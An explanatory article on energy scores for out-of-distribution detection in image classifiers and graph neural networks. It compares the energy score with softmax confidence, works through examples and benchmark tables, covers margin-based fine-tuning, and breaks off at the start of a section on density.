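# Energy scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, from images to graphs

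## Unfamiliar inputs, classifier confidence and graph networks

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of object will name one of the ten whatever picture it receives. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags pictures for which the classifier's answer should not be trusted. It can do this using the energy score, a single number computed from the classifier's raw outputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score for images, and *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to collections of linked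 items, such as papers that cite one another. Both build on earlier work on classifier confidence, and the second also builds on graph neural networks.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes that include automobiles, trucks, birds and frogs. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier for CIFAR-10 is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns ten real numbers, $f_1(x)$ to $f_{10}(x)$, one per class. These raw numbers are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

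$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Suppose there were only three classes, with logits 5, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The classifier predicts the first class, and its *softmax confidence*, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability or MSP, is 0.976.

The CIFAR-10 classifier cannot correctly label an image from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, because none of its ten classes is a digit. Liu and colleagues ran one image from each dataset through the same CIFAR-10 network, which gave the CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and the house number a confidence of 0.99. They chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows that the network can be confident on an unfamiliar input, but not how often this happens.

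An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two kinds of distribution shift. Under semantic shift the categories are new, as when a system that was never trained on bicycles is given a picture of one. Under covariate shift the categories stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a system trained on daytime pictures is given pictures taken at night. The system may still label a car correctly at night, though less often, but any label it gives the bicycle will be wrong. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most detection research concentrates on new classes because a model should make no prediction when the labels themselves differ.

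In practice, the two kinds of shift often occur together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous system whose operating domain changes, which can cause both at once. SVHN against CIFAR-10 also combines them. SVHN's digits are new classes, but they also differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in colour and texture, so a detector can do well on this pair without recognising the classes. CIFAR-100 is a harder test because some of its hundred classes are close to those of CIFAR-10, though none overlap. For example, its pickup trucks resemble CIFAR-10's trucks. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* criticises the usual benchmarks for never specifying which kind of shift they are meant to capture.

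### How a detector works and how to grade it

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score can be any number computed from the input. For now, a higher score means a more familiar input. If the score is above the threshold, the detector accepts the input and the classifier labels it. Otherwise the detector rejects the input as OOD. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, pointed out that adding a detector doesn't change the labels of accepted images, because they still go through the original network.

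Practitioners usually set the threshold by scoring ID images that the network did not train on and choosing a cutoff that accepts a large share of them, conventionally 95%. This requires no OOD images, which is convenient because nobody can collect in advance a sample of every kind of unfamiliar input that might turn up.

Evaluating the detector does require OOD examples, which researchers usually take from another dataset. Accuracy would be misleading because if 99 in 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time. Researchers use two other measures instead.

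The first is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs it accepts, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

If three ID inputs score 8, 7 and 3, and two OOD inputs score 2 and 5, there are six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The 8 and the 7 are higher than both OOD scores, so four pairs are in the right order. The 3 is higher than the 2 but lower than the 5, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

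The second measure, the false positive rate, is calculated at a single threshold. To accept all three ID inputs, the detector must accept anything that scores 3 or more. It then accepts the OOD input that scores 5 and rejects the one that scores 2, so the false positive rate is one half. Raising the threshold to 6 would reject both OOD inputs, but also the ID input that scores 3. Published work conventionally reports FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better.

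Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. These figures are not comparable with FPR95 figures that treat ID as the positive class. AUROC is the same under either convention.

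Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 10%, which is good by the standards of this literature, receives 10,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs. It rejects 90 of the OOD inputs and 500 of the ID inputs, so more than four in five of its rejections are false alarms.

### Softmax confidence as the baseline

A classifier already supplies an obvious score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, its softmax confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) accepted an input if its largest class probability was high and rejected it otherwise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the method as a baseline that is still hard to beat consistently.

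Classifier confidence is often inaccurate, but it detected OOD inputs better than one might expect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95%. They also trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digits, but the AUROC was still 90% because its confidence on real digits was even higher. Confidence was less useful when the two datasets were similar. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC fell to 61% when the OOD text came from weblogs, whose style is close to that of newspapers.

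Even on images, the softmax confidence baseline could be much better. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and scored several kinds of OOD image by softmax confidence. The average confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images was 0.95.

| OOD images | Average confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
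|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.80 | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Classroom scenes | 0.74 | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.83 | 82.7% | 81.8% |

For this network, the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts more than three quarters of the house numbers. Smoothed noise, which contains no objects, gets the highest average confidence of the four.

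Part of the reason is the softmax formula. The probabilities must add up to one over the classes the network was trained on, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that the exponential also turns a modest lead of one logit over the rest into a large lead in probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 105, 101 and 100.

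Hein and colleagues proved a stronger result about ReLU networks, a very common type whose units compute max(0, t). Each unit passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it away from the origin along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $a_k\alpha + b_k$, with a fixed slope $a_k$. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the leading logit and each of the others grows without limit, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. For two classes with slopes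 0.3 and 0.1 and $b_k = 0$, the gap at $\alpha = 10$ is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At $\alpha = 50$ the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995.

The theorem covers almost every direction and assumes only that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region. Identical parts would be very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a fixed constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help far enough out, because the gap between the largest logit and the others still grows without limit.

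The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. To test whether the effect still appears in images, they scaled up images of random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence, then projected them back into the valid pixel range. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, and the network still gave more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the projected images. They concluded from the theorem that techniques which work on a classifier's output cannot identify such inputs as OOD. That goes further than the proof, which concerns only the gaps between logits. The energy score also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, and the proof leaves open whether that level can help detect OOD inputs.

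Later work often compares against three earlier fixes. One is ODIN, by Liang and colleagues, which divides the logits by a large constant called the temperature and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. The shift tends to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and cropped images from TinyImageNet, a 200-class photograph collection, as the OOD data, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, although Liang and colleagues tuned its settings on 1,000 images held out from the same OOD dataset.

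*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its internal network features to the nearest class average, a distance that accounts for how much the features vary and how they vary together. The full method also slightly alters the input and combines several layers of the network. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, it reached an AUROC of 99.1%, against 96.7% for ODIN and 89.9% for softmax confidence.

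Outlier exposure, from Hendrycks and colleagues, adds a large set of known outliers to the training data and a loss term that pushes the network's class probabilities on them towards a uniform distribution. For CIFAR-10, with a large collection of web images as the outliers, this raised the average AUROC over OOD datasets not used in training from 89.3% to 97.8%.

Comparisons among these methods need care. ODIN as first published used samples of the same outliers it was tested on, and outlier exposure needs a large extra dataset, while softmax confidence needs neither. The softmax baseline also varies between networks. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 85.0% in Hein and colleagues' experiment and 89.9% in Lee and colleagues', so a gain of a few points between papers may reflect the network rather than the score.

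### Graphs and graph neural networks

The methods so far judge each input separately, so the result for one photograph doesn't affect the next. In much data, however, the items are connected. Such data is usually represented as a *graph*, which is a set of *nodes* with *edges* between some pairs of them. In Cora, a widely used citation network, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the 5,429 edges are citations. Each node also has a feature vector, which in Cora consists of 1,433 numbers describing the words in the paper. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ stores the edges. It has one row and one column per node, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise.

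*Node classification* means predicting the class of each node, here which of seven subject areas a paper belongs to. Labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a network on the text and citations of every paper in the graph, but with labels for only 20 papers per class, 140 in all.

Their graph convolutional network, or GCN, is the standard example of a *graph neural network* (GNN), a network that computes each node's output from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It builds up a table $H$ with one row of numbers per node, which begins as the table of input features. Each layer updates the table by the rule

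$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an added connection from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of connections, and multiplying $\tilde{A}$ by $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$ on both sides keeps nodes with many connections from dominating the result. $W^{(l)}$ is a learned weight matrix, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The step in which rows of $H$ mix along the edges is called *message passing*.

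In a ring, for example, every node has two neighbours and a self-connection, so before $W$ and $\sigma$ are applied, the rule is a plain average of three values. A node with value 8 between two neighbours with value 2 ends up with (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4. A second layer brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours. In the last layer, each node's row holds its logits, as for an image, but after two layers these logits depend on everything within two steps of the node.

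Message passing brought a large gain in accuracy. On Cora, the two-layer GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly, while a version without message passing, which used only each paper's own words, managed 55.1%. The gap was narrower on Pubmed, a larger citation network, at 79.0% against 71.4%. Label propagation, an older algorithm that passes labels between neighbouring nodes and ignores the text, scored 68.0% on Cora, so the links alone predicted a paper's subject there better than its words did, at least with so few labels to learn from.

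Links can help this much because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. The general name for this tendency of linked nodes to be alike is *homophily*, and *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures it by the edge homophily ratio:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges that join two nodes of the same class}}{\text{number of all edges}}$$

If 8 of a graph's 10 edges join nodes of the same class, $h$ is 0.8. Values near 1 mean strong homophily, and values near 0 mean *heterophily*, where linked nodes tend to differ, as in a trading network where fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers. The ratio is an average over the whole graph, and nodes in some classes may link mostly to their own class while nodes in others do not. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same definition and notes that label propagation is more accurate when neighbours are likely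 to share a label. Wu and colleagues extended the energy score by averaging detection scores over neighbours, which also depends on linked nodes being alike, but in whether they are ID or OOD rather than in class.

OOD detection on graphs covers two tasks. In the graph-level task, each input is an entire graph, such as a molecule, and the detector judges whether the whole graph is unfamiliar. The graphs are separate samples, just as photographs are, and some detection methods for images carry over directly. In the node-level task, the detector judges individual nodes, which may all belong to a single large graph. According to *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025), graph-level methods do not transfer to the node-level task because they assume independent samples, and the node-level task has attracted less research.

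Wu and colleagues include the dependence between nodes in their definition of the node-level problem. Their detector's input is a node and the part of the graph around it, up to a fixed number of steps, so the same node could count as familiar in one neighbourhood and unfamiliar in another. Edges may also connect ID and OOD nodes. In a citation network, a paper from a field that was missing from the training data passes its features on to every paper it cites, and an ordinary paper with several such neighbours can have unusual logits even though its own text is unremarkable.

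## The energy score replaces softmax confidence (2020)

Liu and colleagues replace softmax confidence with a score taken from the denominator of the softmax formula. Their energy score is the logarithm of that denominator, with its sign reversed:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. For the logits 5, 1 and 0, whose exponentials sum to 152.1, the energy is −log 152.1, or about −5.02. The formula uses only the logits, so it works on an already trained classifier.

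Unlike softmax confidence, energy is lower for more familiar inputs, so a detector accepts an input when its energy is below the threshold. Some papers plot $-E$ instead, so that larger numbers mean more familiar inputs.

### Where the formula comes from

The term "energy" comes from statistical physics. An energy-based model assigns a number to every combination of its variables, low for combinations that fit together and high for those that do not. The Gibbs distribution then turns these energies into probabilities. For an input $x$ and a candidate label $y$, it is

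$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/T}}{\sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly the probabilities favour low energies. If two labels have energies of −2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at $T = 1$, but 0.55 and 0.45 at $T = 10$.

At $T = 1$, this is the softmax formula if $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$, so a label with a large logit has a low energy. Any softmax classifier can therefore serve as an energy-based model without retraining. This choice of energy is natural but not unique, because adding the same number to the energy of every label leaves the probabilities unchanged.

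The remaining step is to go from one energy per label to one energy per input. Physicists do this with the Helmholtz free energy, which is the energy a single state would need in order to carry as much weight as all the states together:

$$e^{-E(x)/T} = \sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')/T}$$

Taking logarithms and replacing each $E(x,y')$ by minus the logit gives

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

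which is the energy score when $T = 1$.

The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times that term, so the energy lies between $-f^{\max}(x) - \log K$ and $-f^{\max}(x)$, where $f^{\max}(x)$ is the largest logit. With ten classes, the width of this range is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. The energy reaches the lower end when all ten logits are equal and comes close to the upper end when one logit is much larger than the others.

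Liu and colleagues attribute the low energies of familiar inputs to the way classifiers learn. The standard training loss, called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for an image with correct label $y$. Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to $1 - p(y \mid x)$ and lowers every other logit $j$ in proportion to $p(j \mid x)$. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the first class is correct, and the step acts directly on the logits at full size. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the logits become 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090. The energy falls from −2.41 to −2.59 because the correct logit, which contributes most to the sum of exponentials, has risen.

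This holds for small steps whenever the correct class already has more than half of the probability. For an image that the network gets badly wrong, a step can raise the energy instead, because it mostly lowers a large wrong logit. By the end of training, a network classifies most of its training images correctly, so the argument covers most of them. It doesn't directly apply to images from elsewhere, whose energies depend on how the network generalises. Liu and colleagues also claim that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, which is a stronger claim than the detector needs.

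### The relation to softmax confidence

Taking the logarithm of the softmax confidence shows how the two scores are related:

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = f^{\max}(x) - \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} = f^{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

So the log of the softmax confidence is the energy plus the largest logit. For the logits 5, 1 and 0, this is 5 − 5.025 = −0.025, and $e^{-0.025}$ is the confidence of 0.976. The log confidence is therefore the energy computed after subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which always sets the largest to zero.

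Softmax confidence discards information because it depends only on the differences between logits. For example, one input might have logits 10, 2 and 0, and another 5, −3 and −5. The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each number, so both inputs have a confidence of 0.9996. Their energies are −10.0 and −5.0. No threshold on softmax confidence can separate these inputs, but an energy-based detector scores the second as much less familiar.

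Liu and colleagues argue that the discarded part is useful because ID inputs tend to have both a larger leading logit and a lower energy. The log of the softmax confidence is the sum of these two quantities, so much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs cancels out. They illustrate this with the CIFAR-10 photograph and the SVHN house number, whose confidences are 1.0 and 0.99 but whose energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

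By the formula above, the largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so the difference between them accounts for nearly all of the difference in energy. For any input that a classifier labels with near certainty, energy is almost equal to minus the largest logit.

For uncertain inputs, the other logits do matter. With logits 5, 5 and 0, a network is undecided between two classes and its confidence is 0.50. With logits 5.69, 0 and 0, its confidence is 0.99. Both inputs have an energy of about −5.7, so they score as equally familiar. This is suitable for detecting new kinds of object, because a blurred picture that could be a cat or a dog still shows a familiar class. Energy is much less suitable for catching wrong predictions, since the undecided network has about an even chance of being wrong.

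### Tests on images

Liu and colleagues trained WideResNets, image networks with many units per layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested the same networks with softmax confidence and with energy. The OOD images came from six datasets. Four consist of scene photographs: Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk. The other two are Textures, a collection of close-up patterns, and SVHN. Averages over the six datasets therefore mostly reflect how well a detector separates scenes from objects.

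With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Liu and colleagues report these results for each set, in percent:

| OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
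| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

The average FPR95 fell by 18 percentage points, from about half of the OOD images to a third. The average AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell by 0.9 points on SVHN and 3.3 points on Textures.

The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on all of them. Suppose three ID inputs have familiarity scores of 8, 7 and 3. If one detector gives two OOD inputs a score of 5 each, it accepts both when it accepts all the ID inputs, and its AUROC is 4/6. If another detector gives the OOD inputs scores of 9 and 2, it accepts only one of them, but its AUROC is 3/6 because the other inputs all rank below that one. Similarly, on SVHN and Textures, energy rejects more OOD images than softmax confidence at the 95% setting but must accept more at some stricter settings. For a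 system that can tolerate rejecting many ID images for safety, softmax confidence may be the better score on these two sets.

On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, and the average AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. The AUROC improved on all six sets, but most of the gain in FPR95 came from cropped LSUN, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Over the other five sets, the average FPR95 fell only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and on SVHN it rose slightly, from 84.59% to 85.82%. With either score, the detector accepted about four in five unfamiliar images from these five sets, so it is of little practical use on them.

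Energy helped more consistently on a network trained on SVHN. With CIFAR-10 replacing SVHN among the OOD sets, it lowered the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83% and improved both measures on every set. Detection is easier here because house numbers differ from the other images much more than CIFAR's objects do.

Liu and colleagues also ran ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on the same networks. The figures are averages over the six OOD sets:

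| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| ODIN | 35.71 | 91.09 | 74.64 | 77.43 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.08 | 93.27 | 54.04 | 84.12 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |

Energy did slightly better than ODIN on both datasets, without ODIN's two settings or its change to the pixels. The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than energy on both datasets and a much lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100, even though Liu and colleagues computed it from only the second-to-last layer, while the full method uses several. The averages also combine very different results. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 15.00% of the Textures images, against 52.79% for energy, but 68.57% of the Places365 images, against 40.14% for energy. Energy's main advantage here is that it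 needs no tuning, no extra data and no stored statistics about the training images.

None of these tests uses OOD classes close to the ID ones. Liu and colleagues did use CIFAR-100 as the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 network in a separate comparison with generative models, including JEM, which is also a classifier. The energy score reached an AUROC of 0.87 on CIFAR-100, against 0.91 on SVHN. They give no softmax figure for the same network on CIFAR-100, so the result does not show whether energy does better than softmax when the OOD classes resemble the ID ones.

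Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted Liu and colleagues' paper, raised doubts about how far the results would generalize. They pointed out that the experiments used a single network architecture and only the CIFAR sets as ID data, and one reviewer asked why the averages had no standard deviations. The published version adds the SVHN network but no other architecture. The paper was accepted largely because the method is easy to use, and the official summary of the reviews encouraged tests on more architectures and on data other than images.

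### The effect of temperature

The general energy formula includes a temperature $T$, and ODIN had shown that a large temperature helps softmax confidence detect OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore tried values of $T$ from 1 to 1,000 with their CIFAR-10 network. With the energy score, however, FPR95 rose as the temperature increased. They attribute this to high temperatures making the predictions more uniform and the energies of ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish. They recommend leaving $T$ at 1, so the score needs no tuning.

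The formula shows what changes. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, each exponential is nearly a straight line, and the energy is approximately

$$E(x) \approx -T \log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i(x)$$

The first term is the same for every input, so at high temperatures the score ranks inputs by their average logit instead of their largest. For example, an input with logits 10, 2 and 0 and another with logits 5, 5 and 2 both have an average logit of 4. Their energies are −10.0 and −5.7 at $T = 1$, but −1102.62 and −1102.61 at $T = 1000$. Most of a classifier's evidence that an image belongs to a known class is in the largest logit, and averaging over ten or a hundred classes dilutes it.

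### Fine-tuning a network to separate energies

An ordinary classifier learns only to label its training images. Its training never asks for a gap between the energies of ID and OOD inputs, and any gap that appears is a by-product. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a second use of the score, in which the network trains for a few more rounds on its ID images together with a collection of known outliers. The loss in this stage is the usual cross-entropy on the ID images plus 0.1 times an energy term:

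$$L_{\text{energy}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{ID}} \big(\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})\big)^2 + \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{outliers}} \big(\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))\big)^2$$

Each half is a squared hinge, a penalty that is zero on one side of a fixed value, called the margin, and grows with the square of the distance from it on the other. The penalty is zero for an ID image with energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ and for an outlier with energy above $m_{\text{out}}$.

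For CIFAR-10, the best margins were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. With these margins, an ID energy of −11.19 is 11.81 too high and adds a penalty of 139.5, while an outlier energy of −7.11 is 2.11 too low and adds 4.5. The loss therefore mainly pushes the energies of ID images far below where ordinary training leaves them. This need not change the classification, because adding the same number to all the logits of an image changes its energy but not its class probabilities.

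In describing the training, Liu and colleagues say they chose $m_{\text{in}}$ from −3, −5 and −7, and $m_{\text{out}}$ from −15, −19, −23 and −27, but these ranges are reversed relative to the loss they state. If $m_{\text{in}}$ were −5 and $m_{\text{out}}$ were −23, the loss would not penalize an ID image with energy below −5 or an outlier with energy above −23. Both images in the example above would have a penalty of zero, so the loss would do nothing to separate them.

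The main text evidently swaps the ranges for $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$. In the supplement, Liu and colleagues list the best $m_{\text{in}}$ as −23 on CIFAR-10 and −27 on CIFAR-100, and the best $m_{\text{out}}$ as −5 on both. Their plot of different margins also has separate curves for $m_{\text{out}}$ at −3, −5 and −7. Independent code in pytorch-ood, a library of detection methods, penalises ID inputs above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers below $m_{\text{out}}$, as the formula does (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*). Both margins default to −1 there, which requires no gap between ID and outlier energies, so users need to set them.

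Liu and colleagues also tried a seemingly simpler loss with a single margin, which only requires the energy of an ID image to be lower than that of an outlier by a fixed amount. The difference settled down during training, but the energies themselves kept drifting, and training with two separate hinges was more stable. One reviewer of the paper remained unconvinced that two margins were necessary, but was willing to accept them if they helped to preserve classification accuracy. In the published tests, the results depended little on $m_{\text{out}}$ within the range tried, while setting $m_{\text{in}}$ too low made optimisation harder and detection worse.

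Outlier exposure, the obvious alternative, also trains on known outliers but pushes their class probabilities towards a uniform distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this loss term a weight of 0.5 in their image experiments and fine-tuned most of their networks for ten passes through the training data. With three classes, an outlier with logits 8, 8 and 8 has equal class probabilities, which minimises the outlier exposure loss, but its energy of −9.1 is too low for a margin of −5. An outlier with logits 4, −3 and −3 has an energy of −4.0, which is high enough for that margin, although the network is 99.8% confident in the first class. A network fine-tuned on energy may therefore still have high softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it needs the energy score at test time too.

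For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues used the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes for both methods, and ten epochs of fine-tuning as in the earlier work. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, without the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table gives the average FPR95 over the six OOD sets and the share of ID test images that each network mislabels, in percent:

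| Network and score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, energy | 33.01 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 24.04 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax | 8.53 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 24.30 |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 3.32 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 24.58 |

Training on outliers made more difference than the choice of score. On CIFAR-10, replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered FPR95 by 18 points, and fine-tuning on outliers lowered it by another 30. Test error changed by about half a point at most. (The CIFAR-10 error after energy fine-tuning is 4.98% in the paper's text but 4.87% in its table.) Fine-tuning also improved detection on OOD sets that look very different from the web pictures used as training outliers, such as house numbers, which answers one reviewer's question about whether outliers from one source would help against another.

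Energy fine-tuning also beat outlier exposure on average FPR95, by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. Much of the CIFAR-100 gap comes from SVHN, where FPR95 was 28.97% after energy fine-tuning and 65.91% after outlier exposure. Over the other five sets, the gap is about 5 points. The Mahalanobis distance, which used no outliers, did better than both methods on three of the six sets, including resized LSUN, where its FPR95 was 21.23%, against 64.83% for energy fine-tuning.

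Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a fixed random seed. They averaged each reported figure over ten random batches of test images, which reduces variation from the choice of images but not from the training run. A difference of 5 points could therefore be partly due to chance.

Later work gives another reason for caution. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the energy loss would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly trained network. Write $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ for the probability that an input $x$ came from the ID data and not from the outlier collection. When ID images and outliers count equally, the expected energy penalty for $x$ is proportional to

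$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

for any energy between the two margins. The minimum is the weighted average of the margins:

$$E^*(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, m_{\text{in}} + \big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)\, m_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −23 and −5, an input that is certainly ID gets an energy of −23, a certain outlier gets −5, and an input equally likely to be either gets −14. The class probabilities still match those of an ideal ordinary classifier, because the network can shift all the logits together without changing the gaps between them.

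The ideal energy therefore depends only on $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, and it ranks inputs exactly as an ideal binary classifier trained to separate ID images from outliers would. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so both methods would score the same in the ideal case. The exact margins would not matter either, as long as $m_{\text{in}}$ is the lower one.

Outlier exposure has a different ideal solution, in which the softmax confidence combines $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ with the classifier's certainty about the class. Suppose there are ten classes, and one image is 90% likely to be ID but split evenly between two classes, while another is 50% likely to be ID and, if so, almost certainly a truck. The energy ranking puts the first image ahead, but the ideal outlier-exposure confidences are 0.46 and about 0.55, which puts the second ahead. The energy ranking is optimal if the unfamiliar inputs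 in use resemble the training outliers, but a detector usually has to handle other kinds too, and the extra information about classes may help with those.

These results describe an ideal that real networks only approach, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Energy fine-tuning, outlier exposure and a classifier with an extra class for outliers all performed similarly when trained in exactly the same way. This is hard to reconcile with the gaps Liu and colleagues found, since they too had matched the main training settings. But the 2020 figures come from only one run per method, so the evidence better supports the view that most of the benefit comes from the outliers and less from the particular loss.

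## Whether a classifier's energy tracks how likely an input is

Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as provably aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a higher energy means a less likely input. This is true of a density that the classifier itself defines, but ordinary training does not ensure that this density resembles the one the data came from. If it did, the score would have a justification that does not depend on which OOD datasets are used to test it.

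### The density argument

A probability density gives every possible input a number that is high where data are common and low where they are rare, and that integrates to one over all inputs. Any energy function can define one:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

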